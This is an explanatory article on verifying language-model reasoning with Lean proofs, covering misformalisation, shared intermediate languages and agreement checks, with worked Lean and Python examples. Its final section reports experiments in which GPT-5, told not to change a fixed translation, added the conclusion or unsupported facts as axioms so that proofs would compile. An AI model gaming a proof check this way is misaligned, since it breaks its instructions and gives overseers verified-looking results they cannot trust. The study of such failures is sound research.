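# Checking Language-Model Reasoning with Formal Proofs: Shared Intermediate Languages and Misformalisation

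## What a proof assistant checks, and what a wrong translation gets past it

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user writes a claim and an argument for it in a formal language with exact rules, and the program tests every step against the basic laws of logic. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (known as Coq until 2025) are widely used examples. Now that language models can write formal proofs, researchers also use proof assistants to check the models' reasoning. A model can write a fluent argument that contains a false step, and a proof assistant will reject that step.

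A proof assistant checks only the formal text. A model that starts from a claim in English has to translate it first, and if the translation changes the meaning, a valid proof establishes the wrong claim. One proposed remedy is to have the model write its reasoning in a small intermediate language. Ordinary programs then generate both a formal proof and runnable code from it, so that people can compare the two. A proof assistant already checks a good deal by itself, and how much the comparison adds depends on what those checks cover.

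### The kernel and the statement

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics. This takes so many steps that software has to do the checking. Mathematicians mostly choose Lean, partly because its library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite.

A Lean theorem is easier to read than to write. The following one is adapted from a guide of November 2026 for working mathematicians, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor's *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*:

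```lean
theorem gm_le_am (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The Lean statement translates to "Let x and y be real numbers, neither of them negative. Then the square root of their product is at most half their sum." The brackets hold the variables and the hypotheses, and each hypothesis has a name (`hx`, `hy`) so that the proof can refer to it. The colon at the end of the first line separates the hypotheses from the conclusion. The proof comes after `:=`, and here it is only `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. A real proof would start from the fact that (√x − √y)² cannot be negative.

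The kernel, the small trusted part of a proof assistant, checks the completed proof. Lean's kernel is a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the 2026 lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Designers protect the kernel in different ways. In systems of Isabelle's type, the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, as Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Lean stores the whole proof as an object, which other programs can then check again. With either design, if the statement is fixed and the kernel accepts the proof, nobody has to trust the search tools or language model that produced it, even if the model guessed or failed a thousand times first.

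The largest demonstration so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day later, too soon for anyone to have read it. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on that work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, well before there was a proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the library's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. People had to judge only the short definition of the hypothesis, because machines checked the rest.

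Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, as Lean's creator, de Moura, recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). An independent checker also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the fault within days and have since added more kernels. One of these, described in de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), comes with a proof of its consistency relative to set theory. For an ordinary user, the kernel's checking is now very reliable, and the weak point is the formal statement.

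### Proving, translating a statement, translating an argument

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary prose into a formal language, now usually by a language model. People use the word for different tasks, so success at one can be mistaken for success at another.

Proving a given formal statement is a search problem. In the Riemann proof, for example, the statement was fixed and the kernel could check any attempt. Models have improved so quickly at this because proofs, though hard to find, are easy to check.

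Translating a statement means writing, say, "the square root of 2 is irrational" as a Lean theorem with the same meaning. The translator has to judge what the sentence was supposed to mean, but doesn't have to prove it. The kernel can't check the translation because it never receives the English sentence.

Translating a whole argument is harder still, because every definition, lemma and step of the written text needs a formal counterpart with the same content. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, use a school-level example to show how easily a checked proof can be mistaken for a faithful translation. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. A user asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into a Lean proof. The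 model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result.

So the theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the argument the user submitted is still wrong. The Lean proof settles whether the polynomial can go negative, but a user who wanted the written reasoning checked has learned nothing about it and may well believe it is correct. In a second example, Bastounis and colleagues supplied a correct proof about symmetric matrices that began with a change of basis. The Lean version left out that step, so it was a different proof, though also a correct one.

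The translation problem is older than language models. In their 2026 survey, *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues trace the first autoformalisation experiments to 2014 and the term itself to 2018. In 2022 Wu and colleagues got Codex, an early code-writing model, to translate a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad into Isabelle. Most formalisation was still done by hand then; by Hales's estimate, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing had taken about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a machine formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long and took 11 days.

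### Why compiling is no test

A formal translation is faithful if it means the same as its source. A misformalisation is a translation that the proof assistant accepts as well formed but that is not faithful. When Lean compiles a statement, it checks that every symbol is defined and that every function receives the right kind of object, but it does not check that the statement is faithful.

Fermat's Last Theorem makes the point in one line. A post on Xena, a blog about mathematicians and Lean, gives a version that amounts to

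```lean
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This compiles and looks like the theorem at a glance, but it is false, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one could prove the statement, so asking for a proof would expose the mistake, but many other mistakes leave a statement that can be proved.

The main kinds, with an example of each:

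- A dropped hypothesis. "Every continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous" loses the word "closed", and 1/x between 0 and 1 is then a counterexample.
- Reversed quantifiers. "For every number there is a larger one" turns into "some number is larger than every number".
- Contradictory hypotheses. A theorem meant to show that primes above 2 are odd assumes that p is prime and that p equals 4, so there is nothing for it to be about.
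- The conclusion added as an axiom. The question is whether "Rex barks" follows from the premises, and the translation lists "Rex barks" among them.
- A wrong number type. "p + q = n" becomes "p + q − n = 0" in the natural numbers, where Lean's subtraction stops at 0 and 3 + 3 − 20 is therefore 0.
- A weaker claim. A paper announces a theorem in every dimension, and the Lean file that comes with it proves one of the corollaries.

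The example with p = 4 comes from *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Its proof is short because anything follows from an impossible assumption, including that p is odd. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. The contradiction is easy to spot in two lines of code, but it would be harder to spot in a theorem with fifteen technical hypotheses, two of which cannot both hold.

The subtraction trick comes from *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), which uses it to build a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Because subtraction stops at 0, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this version for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, but when Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, only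 6 equalled 3 + 3. Division has a similar trap because Lean's functions must return a value for every input, and the library sets x/0 to 0. A formula with a zero denominator therefore compiles and has a value.

Of the 290 Lean formalisations in OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers, Xena counts about 38 that do not state their paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said they did, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper could wrongly conclude that the main theorem has been formally checked.

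The effect of a translation error on the proof search depends on whether the error is in the theorem or in a premise. If the translation drops a condition from the theorem, the theorem claims more and may well be false, in which case the search fails. That failure is useful, although it looks the same as failure on a hard problem. Dropping a condition from a premise instead makes the proof easier, because the model has more to work with than the source gave it. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, list the case where "everything that is P is also Q" becomes "everything is Q" in the formal text. They use the term "formalization gaming" for errors where the proof compiles only because the translation is wrong. The definition depends on the outcome, not on what the model intended. It also suggests why acceptance by the kernel is a poor filter for translations,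 since the kernel screens out many errors that make a theorem too strong but accepts those that make it too easy to prove.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, measured how weak the filter is. They built a benchmark of more than 2,000 English statements paired with Lean versions, more than half of which they had altered by fixed rules. Compiling exposed 11 per cent of the altered ones. Rejecting whatever an automatic prover could not prove within a time limit raised this to 41 per cent. (Their abstract attributes the 41 per cent to compiling, but their results table does not.) These figures do not measure how often models make such errors on their own, which other experiments address.

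Lean can mechanically detect an invented axiom or a leftover `sorry` by printing every axiom that a theorem rests on. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a sound result should show only three standard ones. This test works well in ordinary mathematics, but much less well on the kind of everyday reasoning that Kim and colleagues studied, where the model has to enter all the premises of a story as axioms and an extra one does not stand out. The test also does not detect contradictory hypotheses within the theorem itself.

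### The extreme value theorem

A standard theorem of first-year analysis shows several of these effects at once. Mohammad and Sheikh give it in English as "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. A faithful Lean version, with names changed from theirs, is:

```lean
theorem attains_max {S : Set ℝ} (hc : IsCompact S) (hn : S.Nonempty)
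    {g : ℝ → ℝ} (hg : ContinuousOn g S) :
    ∃ m ∈ S, ∀ t ∈ S, g t ≤ g m := by
  sorry
```

In words, if S is a nonempty compact set of real numbers and g is continuous on S, then S contains a point m such that g(m) is at least g(t) for every t in S.

Without `(hn : S.Nonempty)`, the statement still compiles, but it is false, so no prover can prove it. Suppose S is empty. Then S is closed and bounded, so it is compact. Every function g is continuous on S, because continuity on S is a condition on each point of S and there are none. All the remaining hypotheses hold, but the conclusion fails because there is no point m in S.

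The English sentence does not contain the word "nonempty" either. Mathematicians leave it out because they don't normally ask for the maximum of a function over an empty set. A word-for-word translation is therefore false, and a faithful translation has to add the missing condition. A check that compared the texts phrase by phrase would rate the false translation as the closer match.

Another mistranslation keeps the condition but swaps the quantifiers in the last line, which becomes `∀ t ∈ S, ∃ m ∈ S, g t ≤ g m`. This means only that for each point t in S, there is some point m in S where g is at least as large. Taking m to be t proves it, without using compactness or continuity. The function g(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 meets this condition, even though it has no maximum. If a model submits this version with a proof, the kernel accepts it, and the record shows a formal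 proof of a statement that has the hypotheses of the extreme value theorem but not its conclusion.

### One representation, two expansions

The obvious safeguard is for a person to read the statement, which is why Liehr and colleagues advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean. Even the strictest procedure in The Lean Language Reference, which guards against proofs built to deceive, assumes that a human has written the target statement correctly. That assumption is reasonable for the Riemann hypothesis, but less so for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised. Xena reports that the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that no one is known to have checked them all carefully. The same post argues that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through.

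When there are too many translations for people to read, they need a test that a computer can run instead. Mensfelt and colleagues distinguish the equivalence criterion, which defines what "the same meaning" requires in a given task, from the validation criterion, which is the test one can actually run. Compiling is a weak validation criterion. An intermediate language makes other tests possible.

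A language model translates an English argument into an intermediate representation (IR), a structured language between the prose and the final formal text or code. An IR designed for one kind of content, such as plane geometry or tax rules, is also a domain-specific language (DSL). The IR has two expansions, a formal statement with its proof and a runnable program. Each is produced by a deterministic translator, an ordinary program with no language model in it that always turns the same input into the same output. The kernel then accepts or rejects the proof, and a computer runs the program to produce a result.

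A language model may translate the same sentence differently each time, so one correct translation is limited evidence that the next will be correct. Engineers can test a deterministic translator from the IR to Lean, or prove it correct, and then rely on it for every text. A model can then change the meaning only in the step from English into the IR, and the IR is usually shorter and plainer than the Lean code generated from it.

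Software engineers already use a similar scheme. According to Lean's home page, engineers at Amazon's cloud division write an executable Lean model of Cedar, the division's language for rules about who may access what. They prove security properties of the model, then give the model and the production code the same inputs and look for differences. An agreement check tests whether two expansions, or two independent translations, give the same result or are provably equivalent.

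An error in the IR carries over to both the theorem and the program. If the model leaves "nonempty" out of a claim about the largest value in a list, both will lack that condition. This is a common error, and an agreement check that tries only nonempty lists will miss it. Running the program on an empty list would reveal the error, because there is no largest value to return.

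## One statement turned into a theorem and a program: a worked example

The empty list is one case of an error that a theorem and a program can share. This section shows which errors comparing the two catches, using a statement small enough to check by hand. The statement is that the average of the whole numbers from 1 to n is (n + 1)/2. It holds for every n from 1 upwards. For example, the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, and the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

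### Division in Lean

A language model might well write the statement over the natural numbers, because n and all the numbers in the average are natural numbers:

```lean
theorem average (n : ℕ) :
    (∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, k) / n = (n + 1) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

`Finset.Icc 1 n` is the set of natural numbers from 1 to n, and ∑ adds them up. The left side is the sum divided by n, and the right side is the formula. The statement looks like a word-for-word translation, and it compiles.

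The problem is the division sign, whose meaning in Lean depends on the type of the numbers around it. Dividing one natural number by another has to return a natural number, so Lean discards the remainder, and its reference manual gives 21 / 5 as 4. On the integers (ℤ), subtraction no longer stops at 0, but division still rounds. 3/2 is exactly 3/2 only in larger number systems, such as the rational numbers (ℚ).

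At n = 2 the numbers add up to 3, and Lean rounds 3 / 2 on the left down to 1. On the right, (2 + 1) / 2 also rounds down to 1. At every positive even n, rounding removes a half from both sides, so they stay equal. At odd n both sides are already whole numbers. At n = 0 both sides are 0, because Lean sets 0 / 0 to 0 and rounds 1 / 2 down to 0. The theorem is therefore true and provable, but it is about averages rounded down to whole numbers.

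The convention can also make a false claim provable. Take the claim that the average of 1 to n is n/2 for even n. It is false, since 1 and 2 average 1.5, but it is a theorem over the natural numbers because the true average, n/2 + 1/2, is rounded down to n/2.

People make this mistake too. On the Lean community's forum, rzeta0 (2024) asked why Lean had accepted 4/3 as a natural number without warning, and learned that Lean had given it the value 1. Dau (2025) wrote −1/2 in a proof, and Lean treated it as integer division and rounded it down to −1. In both cases other users advised stating the type, as in `(4 : ℚ) / 3`.

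The problem sets used to test theorem-proving models contain many expressions of this kind. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five such sets, about 10,000 statements in total. The checkers raised 538 warnings about integer division, 796 about natural-number subtraction and 1,518 about possible division by zero. These counts are not error rates, because several of the sets are copies of one another and some warnings are false alarms.

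One of the genuine errors is in a set named FormalMath. The problem compares M, the numbers of the form a² + 1, with N, the numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and M is {2, 5, 10, …}, so M lies strictly inside N. In the Lean version b is a natural number, so b² − 4b evaluates to 0 instead of a negative number when b is 1, 2 or 3. The formula then gives 5 for these values instead of 2, 1 and 2. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which lacks the 2 that M contains, so the Lean statement is false and N lies strictly inside M. A program with ordinary arithmetic would return 1 at b = 2, where Lean returns 5.

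### Comparing values with a program

In Python, the average and the formula might look like this:

```python
def average(n):
    return sum(range(1, n + 1)) / n

def formula(n):
    return (n + 1) / 2
```

Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so `range(1, n + 1)` runs from 1 to n. The single slash is ordinary division, so `average(2)` is 1.5.

An agreement check has to compare the right things. If it asks only whether the equation holds, the answer is yes in both languages and the check passes. The mismatch appears when the check compares the value of each side:

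| n | Average in Lean, over ℕ | Average in Python |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | error |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

A check that happened to try only 1, 3 and 5 would still miss it.

Lean can produce its own column of this table because it can evaluate expressions over the natural and rational numbers. It cannot do the same for the real numbers, most of which have no finite description. *PastaLean* (Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil, 2026) therefore generates two Lean versions of a Python program, one over the real numbers for proofs and one over floating-point numbers for running.

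The comparison works here only because a single slash between two integers now means different things in Lean and Python. In early versions of Python, it also rounded down. *PEP 238* proposed the change to ordinary division, which began in Python 2.2 and was completed in Python 3.0. Under the old rule, the program above would have returned 1 at n = 2 and agreed with Lean. The same would happen today if a model wrote `//`, Python's operator for division that rounds down.

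A disagreement also doesn't show which side is wrong, so someone has to check the original English. If the question is how many full teams of five can be formed from 21 people, Lean's natural-number answer of 4 is right and Python's 4.2 is wrong.

### The claim in a typed language

An intermediate language can require that decision before any translator runs. Take a toy DSL in which the model writes:

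```text
claim     average
given     n : natural number, n >= 1
list      L = k for k from 1 to n
division  rational
assert    sum(L) / n = (n + 1) / 2
```

The `division` line is compulsory, and the translators refuse a text without it. One translator produces the Lean theorem:

```lean
theorem average (n : ℕ) (hn : 1 ≤ n) :
    (∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, (k : ℚ)) / (n : ℚ) = ((n : ℚ) + 1) / 2 := by
  sorry
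```

The other produces the program:

```python
from fractions import Fraction

def average(n):
    return Fraction(sum(k for k in range(1, n + 1)), n)

def formula(n):
    return Fraction(n + 1, 2)
```

In the theorem, `(k : ℚ)` makes Lean treat k as a rational number. In the program, `Fraction` is Python's type for exact fractions. Both expansions now give 3/2 at n = 2.

A user can specify much of such a translator as a table. *DSLean* (Rowney, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which the user pairs each expression in an outside syntax with its Lean equivalent. In the paper's small Python example, `int(1)` corresponds to the integer 1 and `float(1)` to the floating-point number 1. The tool translates in both directions and rejects expressions whose types do not fit. In the toy DSL, the `division` line would determine which row of the table applies to the slash.

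The Lean listing has `sorry` in place of a proof, but a fixed program can supply the proof as well. The sum of 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2, because the formula is true at n = 1, and adding n + 1 to it gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, the formula for n + 1. Dividing the sum by n then leaves (n + 1)/2. Many identities have proofs of this form, so a program can fill in a template with the numbers for each one. *SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a compiler that does this for identities, inequalities and divisibility problems. Given the right steps, the compiler exactly reproduced all 2,399 proofs in the paper's collection.

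The theorem now needs the condition n ≥ 1, because at n = 0 the left side is still 0 but the right side is now 1/2. Over the natural numbers, rounding had hidden this case. Some designs make the model deal with such cases explicitly. In *Visored* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a text may contain 1/x only where it follows that x is not 0.

Exact fractions prevent false alarms caused by rounding. Python's single slash returns a floating-point number, which has limited precision. At n = 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, (n + 1)/2 ends in .5, which a floating-point number of that size cannot store, so Python rounds it off. If the translator used the slash, Python's result would differ from Lean's even though the model had formalised the English correctly.

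The compulsory line makes the model choose a kind of division, but the model can choose the wrong one. If it writes `division natural`, the Lean expansion divides natural numbers, the Python expansion uses `//`, and both give 1 at n = 2. The comparison caught this mistake when the model wrote Lean directly, but it no longer does, because both expansions now come from the same mistaken text. However, a reader can see the mistake in the word `natural` without knowing how Lean chooses between kinds of division.

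### A misreading that both expansions inherit

Now suppose a user asks for a formula for the average of the first n even numbers. The numbers 2, 4, …, 2n add up to n(n + 1), so the correct answer is n + 1. The model leaves out the condition that the numbers are even, writes the DSL text above with `division rational`, and gives the answer (n + 1)/2.

The theorem is true, the kernel accepts its proof, and the program runs. The two expansions agree at every n, and at n = 2 both give 1.5. But the average of 2 and 4 is 3, so both are wrong.

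A user who works out that one small case from the original request finds the error immediately. More comparisons between the theorem and the program would not help, because both average 1 and 2. The test case also settles whether the even numbers start at 2 or at 0, which the request left unclear. If they start at 0, the first two are 0 and 2, and their average is 1.

The misreading goes unnoticed partly because the model supplied the formula. If the user had asked for a proof that the average of the first n even numbers is n + 1, the same mistake would have produced the claim that 1 and 2 average 3 when n = 2. No proof of that exists, and the failure to find one would have hinted that something was wrong. A formula in the original request can therefore serve as an independent check, as long as the model copies it correctly.

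### What agreement can detect

The limit applies to any shared representation. Suppose one user wants the average of the first n numbers, another wants the average of the first n even numbers, and the model writes the same DSL text for both. The translators then produce the same theorem and program for both users, so the comparison gives the same result, although one user has a right answer and the other a wrong one. Trying more values cannot separate the two cases, because the English is not an input to the comparison.

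Agreement between two expansions of one representation is therefore evidence about the translators and the conventions of the target languages, but not evidence that the model read the prose correctly. The comparison can still catch translation bugs. Python's `range` leaves out its endpoint, so if one translator mistakenly produced `range(1, n)`, the program would return 1/2 at n = 2 and the comparison would expose the bug. But the comparison can miss errors that the translators share. If both rely on the same parser and the parser drops the last number, both expansions will average the wrong list. In this example the theorem would then be false and the proof would fail, but a claim that remained true despite the missing number would pass undetected.

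A system needs more than the comparison to catch a misreading. Explicit choices, such as the `division` line, help because they give a reviewer something definite to question. Short, readable text also helps. A person who sees "k for k from 1 to n" beside "the first n even numbers" has a fair chance of noticing that "even" is missing, and a better chance if the system also prints the list for n = 4. Both safeguards depend on someone checking the translation, which is less likely when a model produces thousands of them.

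Checking a translation against outside tests takes less human attention. Programming problems often come with sample inputs and outputs, and *FormalizeWithTest*, a small open-source project, uses these to check translations into Lean. For a problem that asks for the sum of two integers, the model writes a specification, which is a Lean condition relating the two inputs to the output. The samples supply numbers, such as 2, 3 and 5, and an automatic prover tries to prove or disprove that they satisfy the condition. No one has to write the program that solves the problem. In a trial on 30 easy problems, a 2024 model produced 17 specifications that compiled. Ten passed their tests, the prover showed that one was wrong, and it could not settle the other six.

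A condition that every output satisfies will pass all tests of this kind, so a good set also needs outputs that the condition should reject, such as 2, 3 and 6. The tests must also be independent of the interpretation they check, because if a model that has already dropped the word "even" is asked for a test case, it will probably produce 1 and 2 with an average of 1.5.

### How common errors change the odds

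Translating the same English twice, separately, can provide evidence about whether the English was read correctly, because each translation requires interpreting it anew. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the two translations tend to contain the same errors. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

Suppose that each translation is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Suppose also that two correct translations always agree, a correct one never agrees with a wrong one, and two independently wrong ones agree one time in ten. The 20 per cent is an assumption, but a reasonable one. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested seven systems that translated 227 statements into Lean in one attempt, and found that the share of statements that compiled exceeded the share that were faithful by 1.3 to 21.2 percentage points.

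If the errors are independent, then out of 1,000 statements both translations are right on 640 and both are wrong on 40. Four of those 40 match. The two translations agree on 644 statements, 4 of which are wrong, or 0.6 per cent. In general, with error rate e and matching rate m, the share of agreed results that are wrong is

e²m / ((1 − e)² + e²m).

Now suppose that the two translations share half of their errors. On 100 of the 1,000 statements, both make the same mistake and so agree. On the other 900, each makes 100 errors, independently of the other. Both are right on about 711 of these and both are wrong on about 11, with the same wrong result on roughly one. The translations therefore agree on about 812 statements, and about 101 of these agreed results, or 12 per cent, are wrong.

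With one shared representation and correct translators, there is only one reading. The expansions agree on all 1,000 statements, and 200 are wrong.

| Source of the two results | Agree | Wrong among those that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two translations, independent errors | 64% | 0.6% |
| Two translations, a tenth of errors common | 68% | 3.4% |
| Two translations, half of errors common | 81% | 12% |
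| One shared representation | 100% | 20% |

If only a tenth of the errors are common to both translations, the error rate among agreed results rises more than fivefold. The matching rate matters less, since only about 6 per cent of the agreed results would be wrong even if two independently wrong translations always matched.

Agreement and the share of wrong answers both rise from the first row of the table to the last, so a high rate of agreement is not reassuring by itself. Independent translations give the lowest share of wrong answers but leave 356 of the 1,000 statements in dispute, which somebody has to resolve or discard.

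Separate translations are not necessarily independent. Two runs of one model may mistranslate the same ambiguous phrase, and two different models may translate it in the same way because they were trained on similar text. Experiments give some idea of how well comparing separate translations works in practice.

### Systems that come close

A literature search in December 2026 found no published system in which a model translates ordinary prose into the representation, fixed translators turn that into both a theorem and a program, and the developers measure how often the two agree.

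PastaLean comes closest on the second and third points, but it starts from a Python program, so there is no prose to misread. Visored starts from a restricted form of mathematical English and can produce Lean, but it has no runnable program to compare with the proof.

In SCOPE, a small language model picks each step from a fixed list of operations, an exact-arithmetic engine carries out the step, and a compiler writes a Lean proof containing the engine's numbers. Lean accepted the proofs for 191 of 218 test problems. When Zhou and Li replaced the model's steps with the correct ones, Lean accepted all 218, so the 27 failures came from the model's choice of steps. The problems were already in formal notation, so the experiment does not test whether the model can read English.

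In *BRIDGE* (2025), the model starts from a description of a programming problem. It writes the code, the specification and the theorems one after another, often guided by a draft in the style of OCaml or Haskell. No fixed program generates the rest from this draft. The model can therefore make a mistake at each stage, and a mismatch between the code and a theorem might come from any of them.

So no one has directly measured how many errors the comparison catches when a model writes the shared text, or how many of the remaining errors are misreadings. The available evidence comes from systems that implement part of the scheme and from experiments on how often models change the meaning when they write Lean directly.

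## Direct translation into Lean: how often models change the meaning

The error rate of such translations is hard to measure because somebody has to judge whether each Lean statement means the same as the English. Two experiments from 2026 avoid most of that work. One team examined cases that showed a warning sign, such as a model proving both a claim and its opposite. The other deliberately put errors into reasoning steps and counted how many of the false steps were translated into provable theorems. In both experiments, the models wrote Lean without an intermediate language.

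### Logic problems in one stage

Kim and colleagues asked whether a model that writes both the translation and the proof will distort the translation to make the proof succeed. They chose everyday logic problems over mathematics because Mathlib already defines words such as "prime" and "continuous", whereas in a story about birds or medals the model has to define every term itself.

A made-up example shows how much freedom that leaves. The premises are "Pip is a bird" and "Every healthy bird can fly", and the question is whether Pip can fly. The right answer is "uncertain", because no premise says that Pip is healthy. A faithful translation is:

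```lean
axiom Obj : Type
axiom pip : Obj
axiom Bird : Obj → Prop
axiom Healthy : Obj → Prop
axiom Flies : Obj → Prop
axiom P1 : Bird pip
axiom P2 : ∀ x : Obj, Bird x → Healthy x → Flies x

theorem pip_flies : Flies pip := by
  sorry
```

The first five lines set up the vocabulary, and P1 and P2 are the premises. No proof can replace the `sorry`. But a model could add `axiom P3 : Flies pip`, which assumes the conclusion, or `axiom P3 : Healthy pip`, which is plausible but is not in the story. It could also leave `Healthy x →` out of P2. After any of these changes, Lean would accept a proof that Pip can fly.

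The experiment used 303 problems. Of these, 203 came from FOLIO, a collection of short stories with conclusions that are true, false or uncertain, and 100 came from Multi-LogiEval, whose problems require chains of three to five inferences. OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that shows its reasoning, each went through the problems three times. If Lean rejected the code, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to a total of three attempts.

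In the one-stage design the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together, under one of three sets of instructions:

- Baseline. The model decided for itself whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain.
- Directed. One run told the model to prove the conclusion true, and another told it to prove the conclusion false. It could report failure.
- Nudged. The instructions were the same as in the directed runs, with a hint that a literal translation "may not be sufficient" and without the worked example of an honest failure.

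Asking a model to prove both a conclusion and its negation is a useful test of its translation. Unless the premises contradict each other, a faithful translation allows at most one of these proofs, so a model that produces both has changed the meaning.

The Lean code compiled in 87 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. In the baseline runs, the models answered "uncertain" on 27 to 43 per cent of problems, and 94 to 98 per cent of their true-or-false answers were correct.

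When directed to prove a conclusion, the models mostly gave up when they should have. Only 72 of FOLIO's 203 conclusions are true, so a perfect solver told to prove them all would fail on 65 per cent. GPT-5 failed on 66 per cent. With the hint, its failure rate fell to 62 per cent, slightly below a perfect solver's, so it proved some conclusions that it should not have. The share of correct answers among the proofs on FOLIO also fell, from 94 per cent in the baseline to between 86 and 92 per cent in the directed and nudged runs.

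A faithful translation can still lead to a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, examined 124 wrong answers from the one-stage runs and found the translation faithful in 95. Some of the problems are themselves faulty. In one FOLIO story, one premise is that James works in the lab and the next is that he doesn't, and Lean can prove anything from that contradiction.

Of the 29 unfaithful translations, 11 added a common-sense fact missing from the premises, such as Pip's good health. Four confused "some" with "all", and only two assumed the conclusion outright. The hint seems to have had an effect, since 17 of the 49 errors in runs with the hint were unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other runs. The two-direction test gave a similar result on FOLIO. After Kim and colleagues removed eight faulty problems, only four remained on which a model had proved both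 directions, and in all four the model was GPT-5 with the hint.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models did not systematically game the translation in one stage. This seems fair for these two models under this mild pressure. It is weaker evidence that the translations were faithful, because the search for errors started mainly from wrong answers and double proofs. A mistranslation that happens to give the right answer produces neither, and the experiment does not measure the overall error rate of the translations.

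### Fixing the translation before the proof

One precaution is to settle the translation before attempting a proof. In the two-stage design, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. It then received that text and the original English, with instructions to add the proof and change nothing else. Finally, a program compared the axioms from the two stages.

GPT-5 ignored the instruction and added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12 per cent. The judge classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In another 17 GPT-5 added common-sense knowledge, in 13 it added facts with no basis, and in 12 it made the axioms contradictory. It seems to have added axioms mainly when stuck. On problems where it added them in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, against 1.31 for the others.

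DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors usually occurred in the first stage, where the comparison could not detect them.

In one FOLIO problem, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Proving this requires a rule that whoever wins the most medals at a place wins the most at the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, as a statement about a place, so it could not prove the conclusion. In the second stage it added the conclusion as an axiom but still answered "uncertain", apparently because it treated its own proof as illegitimate.

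DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", then proved the theorem in one step and correctly answered "true". The inference from Tokyo to the Games was the only part of the problem that needed checking, and the Lean proof does not check it. Most people would make the same inference without noticing, so the misreading is understandable.

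Comparing the two stages is an agreement check. It catches GPT-5's extra axiom because the axiom appears in only one stage, but it misses DeepSeek-R1's premise because the second stage inherits it from the first. Both stages then share an error, as in the worked example, but here the error comes from a real system.

Separate runs differed more than separate stages did. In the two-stage design, the models gave the same answer in all three runs on only 61 to 72 per cent of problems, compared with 79 to 98 per cent in one stage. Kim and colleagues found that the premise "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about some person in one run and about every person in another. Comparing runs would have caught that mistake, so a second translation by the same model has some value, although nobody measured how often different runs made the same mistake.

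The design may have encouraged the additions. The second stage had no way to send a poor translation back, so a model with an unprovable theorem could only report that it was stuck or change the text. If the model could revise the translation openly, it might invent fewer axioms, or it might just make the same changes earlier.

### What a model judge misses

Most of these counts depend on the judge. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, all from cases that had already raised a warning, and found six in which it had missed an error. The judge missed the error in the medal problem, and it also wrongly flagged translations that used different but equivalent wording.

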